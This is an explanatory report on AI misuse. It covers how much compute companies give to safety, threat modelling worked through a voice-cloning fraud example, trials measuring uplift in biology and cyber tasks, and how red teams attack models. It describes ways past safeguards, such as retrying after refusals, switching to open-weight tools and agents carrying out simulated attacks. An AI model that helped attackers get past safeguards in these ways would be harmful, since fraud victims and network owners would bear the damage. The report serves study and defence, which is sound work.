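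Anthropic disclosed more in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before offering shares to the public. Gan uses the filing's accounts to show that serving paying customers took up at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. The filing has no line for safety, and it describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", which Anthropic plans as a total and not by individual workload.

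Outsiders have to estimate the figures for other companies. Epoch AI divides the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for safety. Its figures for Anthropic come from press reports about the company's projections.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
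| Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026 | Anthropic | The company's own estimate |
| Paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 | Anthropic's share filing, as Gan reports it | An upper limit based on financial accounts |
| Research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 | Epoch AI, as Gan reports it | An outside estimate |
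| Research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025 | Epoch AI, as Gan reports it | An outside estimate |
| OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 | Testimony by OpenAI's president, as Epoch AI reports it | A company's statement of its plans |

Spending on safety can grow rapidly even when its share of total spending stays constant. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. If safety's share stayed the same, its compute spending also quadrupled, but so did spending on the capabilities that safety researchers have to keep up with.

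None of these sources shows how much any company spends on preventing misuse, how many of its staff work on it, or how many hours of testing a model gets before release. Companies are under little pressure to disclose these figures. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

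### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for safety. In July 2023 it pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had already secured to "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The pledge tested whether a company would set aside a large, fixed amount of compute for safety when its products needed the same chips, though it was not about misuse.

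OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company that month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not publish figures that could confirm or refute this. Later that year Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the number of people working on the safety of very advanced AI at the company had fallen from about 30 to 16.

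In any case, the pledge would have covered a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew, because it applied only to compute secured by July 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. If "secured" meant capacity already installed, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only about 2% of the company's capacity two years later. If it included chips on order, the share would have been larger. A company that wants safety research to keep pace with its models has to promise a share of future compute, and outsiders can check the promise only if the company reports how much compute that research used.

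### How long companies test

Time is also limited, especially just before a release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous capabilities, down from months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

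OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Both the reply and the report could be accurate. A program can run thousands of attacks overnight, so a shorter test may still involve more attempts. But automated tests mostly find the problems their designers thought of, and studies of whether a model helps novices do better at a dangerous task take weeks because people work slowly.

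The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure of effort, but it still limits which kinds of testing are possible. Timing also matters, because tests on an early version may miss what the final model can do, and tests that finish just before launch leave little time to fix problems.

Companies sometimes delay sales for safety. Anthropic says in its filing, as Gan reports, that it has sometimes postponed a launch, or offered a new model to only some users at first, so that its safety work could catch up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to look like a normal business. A filing for investors is a poor guide to a company's safety effort, because the company has reason to make its safety spending look affordable.

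### A model of the trade-off

If a company wanted to do more safety research, it would have to take the compute from somewhere. Gan's economic model asks whether it should come from capability research or from customers. A single company divides its compute into three shares:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for serving customers. The total amount of compute, K, doubles every six months in Gan's main scenario, so a constant share gets more and more compute. Research also goes faster as models improve, because the company uses its own models to do it. For a model of given ability, the pace of capability research is proportional to

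(xK)^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pace responds to compute. At ε = 1, halving the compute would halve the pace. Gan's main case uses ε = 1/2, so halving the compute only slows the pace to about 71% of what it was.

The starting shares are 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Suppose the company doubles safety's share to 10%. If the extra five percentage points come from capability research, x falls from 50% to 45% and the pace falls to √(45/50), or about 95%, of what it was. If they come from customers, x stays at 50% and the pace doesn't change.

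| | Capability, safety and customer shares | Pace of capability research | Pace of safety learning | Value of current service to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50, 5, 45 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Five points from capability research | 45, 10, 45 | 95% | 121% | 100% |
| Five points from customers | 50, 10, 40 | 100% | 121% | 94% |

Under Gan's assumptions, doubling the safety share raises the pace of learning by only about a fifth. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Gan also values service to customers by the square root of their share of compute, so a cut in that share reduces the value by a smaller proportion.

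Taking compute from capability research delays customers' access to better models and to the compute that research will no longer need once development is complete. The table shows no loss to customers, but it leaves out these delays. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and a five-point cut would delay its end by about 18 days.

#### Which source costs less

Compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research, and which causes the smaller loss depends on how much of the spare compute can serve customers when development ends. If nearly all of it can do so at once, customers lose a lot from a delay, and in the main scenario taking the compute from them now causes the smaller loss. If none of it can, taking it from capability research does. The two losses are equal when customers would receive 63.5% of compute after development ends.

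The current division of compute also matters. When capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, giving up one point of it causes so little delay that it becomes the better source of compute for safety research, whatever customers could use later. According to Anthropic's accounts for early 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that more safety research there should come at the expense of capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025 is about half, well below the threshold. The answer also reverses if ε, which nobody has measured well, is below 0.31 or above 0.85.

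In Gan's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Giving customers up to 11.5% less service over the period, and using the freed compute for safety at a constant rate, lowers that to 58%. Using more of it early lowers the chance to 51%, because safety knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, using more of the compute early lowers it to 14%.

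None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research to fit the same example. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumed, slowing capability research would reduce the danger less than taking compute from customers, because a slower company spends longer at each dangerous stage. The model shows which assumptions decide the answer, but it can't show how large the safety share should be.

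#### Where misuse would change the model

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan mentions misuse only briefly, as one reason risk builds up while an AI model is in use. In Gan's model, the danger does not depend on how much compute goes to customers. In a model of misuse, it probably would, because every new user is a possible attacker and a larger service gives attackers more resources. Cutting customers' share of compute might then lower the risk directly, in addition to freeing compute for safety research.

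The danger from misuse would also continue after development ends, because criminals would still be there. In Gan's main scenario, the danger is assumed to end once the company has AI that can beat top experts, so the company needs to stay in control only until then. Gan also tests a version in which danger continues, and the 63.5% threshold barely changes. But the danger in that version is still loss of control, and it still fades as safety knowledge grows. Attackers learn too, so knowledge about stopping them may become less useful over time.

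### Do the two kinds of work compete?

Safety and capability research compete when they share a fixed pool of chips, but one project can advance both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method, and it became a standard way of making chatbots useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Developers also use the method to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

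Such spillovers reduce what a company gives up by doing safety research, since some of the compute used for it also improves the product. Gan examined how they affect a regulator who has to set the three shares in advance, without knowing how safety research works. In ten versions of the model without spillovers, this ignorance raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points over the best informed choice at the main budget. With spillovers, the increase reached 5.9 points when customers could use all the spare compute. Safety research that also speeds up capability causes less delay than the regulator had allowed for, so the regulator could have required more of it.

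Spillovers also make it easier to evade a rule that requires a minimum share of resources for safety. A company that must use 10% of its compute for safety could relabel as safety work what it would have done anyway to improve its product. An inspector would then have to judge what a project is for, which is much harder than measuring how many chips it uses.

*Safetywashing*, the 2024 paper that warned against presenting capability gains as safety progress, shows how common the overlap is. Richard Ren and colleagues combined many language models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Several correlated strongly, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

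A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Truthfulness matters even if it improves on its own, and the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce some of the correlation. But such a benchmark is a poor measure of extra effort on safety. Silva and Oduro addressed this problem by putting general gains in reliability in a separate class, which is one reason their 6.4% is lower than other counts.

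General progress in AI helps least with preventing misuse. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models scored higher on a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which made their safety scores worse. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits likewise came from general improvements. Developers can expect capability research to make answers more truthful, but they will have to work separately on keeping dangerous help from people who would misuse it.

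That separate work can still pay for itself. A company earns less from a finished model if it holds the model back because the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic at first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a safeguard that reliably stopped attackers could have let it sell to a much larger market. On this view, safeguards are part of the product, and spending money on them lets a company sell it sooner.

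The argument works only as far as safeguards can tell malicious users from legitimate ones. A filter that blocks every request for an exploit also blocks the maintainer who needs one to prove that a flaw is real. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe developers as trying to minimise a range of harms while keeping their systems helpful, which includes not refusing too many requests. A crude safeguard makes it harder to do both, and the customers it turns away may go to a competitor. A more precise safeguard costs more to develop but loses fewer sales.

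Companies also have less commercial reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, such as strangers whose voices are cloned by fraudsters. A consent check would protect those strangers, but it would cost the company money and slow down every customer.

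## How does threat modelling turn a vague worry into an estimate of risk?

A company considering a consent check for its voice cloner needs to know roughly how much fraud the check would prevent. A threat model can help where a vague worry about "bad actors" can't, because it sets out who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI system would help them. The company can then estimate the risk by assigning a probability to each step, although the estimate is only as good as those probabilities.

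### Origins in computer security

Software engineers developed threat modelling to find weaknesses in a program before attackers did. In 1999 two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, wrote a checklist called STRIDE, which names six kinds of threat, such as impersonating another user or tampering with data. An engineer draws a diagram of the program, marks the places where it accepts input from strangers, and goes through the list at each one. Later methods are organised around the attacker's actions. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides a break-in into stages, and defenders can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, records the tactics and techniques that real attackers use.

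General-purpose AI models don't fit this tradition well. In ordinary software security, the attacker's target is the program. But a fraudster can misuse a voice cloner without breaking into it, and the victim may never have heard of it. Most of the crime happens where the developer can't see it. A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses, so the list of its possible misuses is open-ended. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by combining types of actor, target and method of attack, then choosing a representative set of combinations to study closely.

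### A fraud, step by step

An analyst starts by naming the actor and the aim. The actor's skill matters because help that greatly improves an amateur's chances may be useless to a spy agency. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades attackers on a five-level scale, from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. In the example here, the actor is a small-time fraudster who phones older people, pretends to be a relative in trouble and asks for money. All the numbers in the example are illustrative.

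Next come the stages of the crime, each with the fraudster's chance of success if the earlier stages have gone well.

| Stage | Without the voice cloner | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a victim and learn about the family | 80% | 80% |
| Get the victim on the phone | 50% | 50% |
| Convince the victim that the caller is a relative | 10% | 25% |
| Collect the money before anyone intervenes | 50% | 50% |
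| Whole fraud | 2% | 5% |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. Without the cloner, for instance, it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02.

Convincing the victim is the hardest stage, so help there matters most. If AI made the choice of victims perfect but did nothing else, the fraudster's overall chance of success would rise only from 2% to 2.5%. Analysts can also identify the hardest stages by the resources they require. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study of AI-assisted cyberattacks that defines a bottleneck as any step that takes at least 10% of the attacker's resources. The study then estimates how much AI reduces the resources needed for each bottleneck.

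Uplift is the difference the model makes compared with the tools people already have. If fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year, and 20 succeed without the cloner but 50 succeed with it, the uplift is 30 successful frauds a year.

Now suppose the company adds a consent check that denies help in 80% of the 1,000 attempts, and the fraudsters it turns away carry on without the cloner. Of those 800 attempts, 2%, or 16, succeed. Of the 200 that still get help, 5%, or 10, succeed. The total is 26, six above the baseline of 20.

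Those six frauds are the remaining risk. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much the victims lose and how many legitimate users the check turns away, such as people who want to recreate a voice lost to illness.

### Retries and open-weight models

The figure of 26 assumes that fraudsters take no for an answer. If each new try has the same 80% chance of refusal, independently of the others, the chance of refusal every time in *n* tries is 0.8ⁿ. The expected number of successful frauds is then

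20 + 30 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

This comes to about 35 with three tries per attempt and about 47 with ten, at which point the safeguard has lost nearly all its value. Real tries are rarely independent. A company can close an account after several refusals, which would make retries less useful. But a fraudster who finds a way past the check can reuse it and tell others, so the safeguard would fail faster than the formula suggests.

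Fraudsters can also switch tools. Suppose the 800 that the company turns away use an open-weight voice cloner, which has no enforceable consent check and gives them a 4% chance of success. They succeed 32 times, and total frauds rise to 42. The company's consent check then prevents eight frauds, down from 24 in the original example.

The open-weight model also changes the baseline. Without the company's cloner, fraudsters using the open-weight one would still have succeeded 40 times. The company's product adds ten frauds to that number without the check and two with it. With the check in place, the company can truthfully say that its product makes little difference, but victims still face 42 frauds, up from 20. If every developer compares its product only with those already available, each can find a small increase while the total keeps growing.

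The number of attempts can also change. If cloning makes fraud so easy that attempts double to 2,000, 52 frauds would succeed despite the original consent check, even if no one retried or switched tools.

### How researchers measure uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to a group with the AI model or a control group with only the internet, give both groups the same task, and have judges score the results without knowing who had the model. Trials are slow and costly, and for dangerous topics the task has to be a harmless substitute or a written plan.

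Comparing models with experts is easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of the institute's tests, describes models rapidly passing expert baselines. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. But a model that answers questions as well as an expert gives no uplift if its user could have found the same answers online or can't act on them.

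Proxy benchmarks test a model alone on tasks that stand in for part of a harmful act. For cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long they take human experts. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Such tests can keep up with new models, but they don't show what a criminal would achieve with the model's help.

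### Trials in biology

Early trials found little uplift from AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two of them. OpenAI compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. Those with GPT-4 were at most mildly more accurate on questions about creating biological threats, and the difference could have been due to chance. The research organisation RAND had teams write attack plans, some with chatbots that used models from the summer of 2023. The plans from teams with a chatbot were not significantly more or less viable than the others.

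More recent results depend on whether participants worked at a computer or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on hard questions and computer-based problems, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't using them as effectively as they could have. The design was weaker than a full randomised trial because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order.

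In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks on harmless tasks that represented steps in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it, though people with AI got further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

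AI may still help in a laboratory despite this null result. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

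The largest trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People with little relevant training wrote attack plans, and experts scored them without knowing which writers had used Amazon's unreleased model. One group had the model from the start, another had only internet search, and a third planned without the model and revised with it on a second day. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, came to at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

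Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a retest the model fell below the threshold. In every domain, experts rated some of the model's instruction as good as an expert teacher's, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry, so a model can give expert-level advice without providing material uplift. Because nobody revised a plan without the model, some of the improvement on the second day may have come from extra time.

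Companies' own pre-release tests can be much smaller. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial with eight to ten people in each condition, which gave uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well the company's Beam model and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices write a plan. The result was not statistically significant. Like the comparison between the voice cloner and its open-weight rival, this trial measures only what Beam adds beyond Kimi K3 and omits whatever Kimi K3 had already added.

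### Trials in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a null result can go out of date within months. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three simulated attacks, and almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, completion rates were 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates were generally too uncertain to rule out chance.

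The models' safeguards affected these results. Half the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the companies' safety filters were off, so an uplift figure from one setting can't simply replace one from the other.

A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to newer Anthropic models working as agents. Using simple prompts that required no hacking knowledge, the models solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20 in total. In the earlier trial, people had to turn a chatbot's advice into working attacks, whereas an agent could carry out the attacks itself. The targets were unpatched and undefended, so the result applies best to neglected systems.

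In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and gave one of each pair an AI agent for eight hours. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. The same agent working alone scored well on the outer systems but never reached the internal network. The best individual score came from someone without AI, so access to the agent did not outweigh every difference in skill.

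| Trial | Participants | Control or comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Internet only | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet only | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
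| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training | Internet only | Material uplift in one of four weapon domains |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of varied skill | No AI | Mostly insignificant uplift |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 people in matched pairs | No AI | Mean score of 66 with AI, 27 without |

These trials differ in their tasks, participants and models, so their results can't be averaged into one figure for uplift, but they do support separate estimates for each stage of a harmful act. In biology, the evidence of uplift is much stronger for answering questions and planning than for laboratory work.

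### From trials to quantitative risk models

A trial measures uplift on a task, while a risk model estimates the harm that follows. Murray and colleagues, who work mainly at the nonprofit SaferAI, calculate expected annual harm as

actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

In the fraud example, 100 fraudsters might each make ten attempts a year, with an average loss of $5,000 per successful fraud. Victims would lose $100,000 a year at a 2% success rate and $250,000 at 5%.

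Murray and colleagues used this approach for nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. They first used case studies and records of past attacks to estimate the harm these attacks cause without useful AI. They then estimated the effect of AI using two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). Experts judged how an AI able to solve a given task would change each factor in the formula.

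Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one ransomware scenario. For every factor and level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated again. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible losses that reflects the experts' uncertainty.

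This took so much of the experts' time that Murray and colleagues used a language model, acting as five different experts, for the other scenarios. On the scenario both assessed, the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's.

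By the models' estimates, the best AI of late 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The phishing result is shaky because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the language model in effect had to guess from hacking skill how much AI would help with persuasion. The calculations also assume that attackers have full use of an AI's dangerous abilities, so they show the risk before safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

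The Amazon trial used experts' estimates at a different point in the calculation. Specialists judged how likely each plan was to succeed, and Gupta and colleagues compared the average with the record of past plots. For radiological weapons, the more cautious group of specialists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 23%. In the historical database, three of 42 radiological plots, or 7%, reached that stage. The comparison provides some check on the specialists' judgements, but three cases are very few, and the specialists were judging plans on paper.

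The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the safety research agenda, calls for better threat models of cyber misuse and harder tests of AI's offensive abilities. For biological and chemical weapons, it calls for uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Developers of open-weight models should test for the worst case before release, including by deliberately retraining the model for harm. The Singapore Consensus also warns that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on what a model could do. The uplift measured in a trial should also be read as a lower limit, since a more skilled user or better tools might raise it.

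### Are the numbers invented?

Critics can fairly say that multiplying guesses makes them look like measurements. The errors also multiply. If each of the four factors in the risk formula could be half or twice its estimate, the true harm could be anywhere from one sixteenth of the result to sixteen times the result. The experts in the ransomware study sometimes struggled with the task. One gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large.

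Murray and colleagues reply that a numerical estimate can be useful even when it is wrong. If a model predicts that damage will grow tenfold and it doesn't, people can look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will grow "significantly" is much harder to check. Separate estimates for each factor also let experts see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the damage from each attack.

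That is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. Murray and colleagues compare their aim with aviation, where US regulators require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But AI misuse has nothing similar to aviation's enormous record of flights. For now, the calculations are better at showing which assumptions matter than at producing reliable estimates. In the fraud example, the analyst can see, even without an exact success rate, that persistent retries could make the safeguard ineffective.

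### Do dramatic threats get too much attention?

Most of the trials concern weapons or break-ins, and none measures whether AI helps people defraud pensioners or make sexual images of their classmates. Yet the Singapore Consensus cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. If only weapons and security specialists draw up the list of threats, they may leave out harms that others would notice.

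In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 members of the public in the United States to imagine uses of AI and describe how each might fail or help someone with bad intentions. The method drew partly on threat modelling in computer security. Participants raised harms that complemented experts' lists, including a loss of trust in institutions.

The usual argument for studying extreme threats is that a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh many common harms. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an attack that kills a million people averages 1,000 deaths a year. Researchers also need to study such attacks before they happen, whereas they can study fraud and sexual deepfakes from past cases. The Singapore Consensus describes the science of preventing image-based abuse as comparatively mature and identifies adoption of existing methods as the main obstacle.

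This justifies running the weapons trials but not leaving fraud out. A count of past frauds doesn't show how many of them needed AI, which a trial could test. A simulated fraud on consenting volunteers would also be far easier to run than an eight-week trial in a biology laboratory.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers can't make a model safe in itself, because whether an output is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email can read exactly like an ordinary business email, with the danger in a link the fraudster adds later. A model that refused to write anything a fraudster could use would be useless to honest people. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance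 in the systems that scan email.

The fraud example supports them. Suppose banks delay unusual transfers, which cuts the fraudster's chance of collecting the money from 50% to 25%. With no consent check on the voice cloner, successful frauds fall from 50 to 25, slightly fewer than the 26 that remained with the consent check alone. The delay also works against people who use an open-weight cloner. If the consent check stays and everyone it turns away switches to the open-weight model, the delay reduces the total from 42 to 21.

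A developer can reply that it controls more than the model, because its product also includes context about how customers use it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see an account's earlier requests and notice when one customer clones dozens of strangers' voices. The developer doesn't have this context when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, so the objection is strongest in that case.

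The model's abilities still matter a great deal. Sperisen and colleagues repeated the cyber challenges with the same targets and with prompts that required no expertise, and newer agents solved problems that nearly everyone had failed to solve in the earlier trial. Outside defences may also be too slow or too weak for some harms. For example, a health service cannot pause an epidemic the way a bank can hold a transfer for a day.

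Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more persuasive for fraud and phishing than for biological weapons. A complete threat model can cover both cases because it includes the AI's capabilities, the attacker's other tools and the defences around the victim. But AI developers control only some of those defences. The voice-cloning company can add a consent check next week, whereas the transfer delay needs the banks' agreement and would inconvenience honest customers.

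## How does red teaming work, and what can it show?

Once the voice-cloning company has its consent check, it needs to know how easily a fraudster could get past it, and the usual way to find out is red teaming. People or programs act as attackers, try to make the system produce harmful output or take harmful actions, and report what worked so that the developer can fix it. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but failed attacks are only weak evidence that it is safe, because a different attacker might have succeeded.

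*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. The system's defenders in such exercises are called the blue team.

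In one of the first large red-teaming exercises on language models, described in the 2022 paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to get a chatbot to say something harmful. At each turn the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack's success on a five-point scale. The team collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with different safety measures. Among models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed little trend with size. Models that drafted many replies and showed only the least harmful ones were the hardest to attack, but they were often merely evasive.

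### From scope to retest

Suppose a developer is about to release a coding agent and fears that criminals will use it to break into networks. The developer uses its threat model to decide which attackers and steps to test. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI does this kind of testing for AI labs, businesses and governments. Scale starts with a written list of eight kinds of attacker capability to test, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

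The scope must also state which system the team will attack. A model by itself has only the refusals it learned in training. The finished product may add account checks, monitoring and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model the company released in September, includes many tests of the model without those added safeguards. These tests show how well the model's own refusals hold up, but they overstate how easily a customer could get past the finished product's safeguards.

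Next, the team decides what counts as a violation. The topic of a request is a poor guide, because harmless and harmful answers can share a topic. Oathout and colleagues compare a description of ransomware with a functioning copy, which a criminal would need to lock a hospital's files. Scale's graders therefore judge the request and the answer separately. They first judge what the user asked for by reading only the request, because a dangerous answer would make an innocent question look malicious. Then they judge how far the answer took the user towards causing harm by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives working code rather than an explanation no longer has to write the code and needs only to find a target.

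Severity depends on both judgements. A working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Scale calls the second judgement "capability uplift", but it comes from reading a transcript, whereas a randomised trial measures what people can do.

The developer then chooses testers and decides how much information and access to give them. A tester with an ordinary account works under the same limits as most attackers. A tester who knows how the safeguards work, or can switch one off, finds weaknesses faster and can tell which safeguard failed. Tests of agents also need a sealed environment, because some cyber tests in 2026 affected real systems. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced isolated environments with restricted network access.

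Scale scores each conversation as a whole, because several harmless-looking answers can add up to a working tool. The score depends on what the person asks for, whether or not they claim to be a security professional. When Scale tests a coding agent, it has the agent write and run code, and security experts then judge whether what the agent built is dangerous.

To repair a weakness, the developer can train the model to refuse a kind of request, adjust a classifier or limit who gets access. The team then repeats the attacks that worked, but it needs to try others too, since a model can learn to recognise those attacks without becoming harder to attack in other ways. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran a fixed set of attacks, half of them from an attacker program that had supplied no training data. The team also has to repeat legitimate requests,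 because a repair can block those too.

### Who plays the attacker?

Different attackers find different weaknesses, so a large exercise usually combines several kinds.

| Attackers | What they add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | They can judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory or on a network | They are scarce, expensive and slow |
| Crowdworkers | They bring many backgrounds and ideas | They recognise offensive text more easily than dangerous technical detail |
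| Automated attackers | They make thousands of attempts and can repeat them on each new version | They tend to search where their designers pointed them |
| Outside institutes | They have less stake in the launch and know several companies' systems | They depend on the developer for access and repairs |

Experts matter most when harm depends on technical detail. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In one scenario, teams worked on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for another recent Anthropic model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10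 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Counting refusals could not have shown that the model saved so much time or that the plans were weak.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next danger level for biology, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed that conclusion. The objection applies to any exercise that reports a score without a threshold set in advance.

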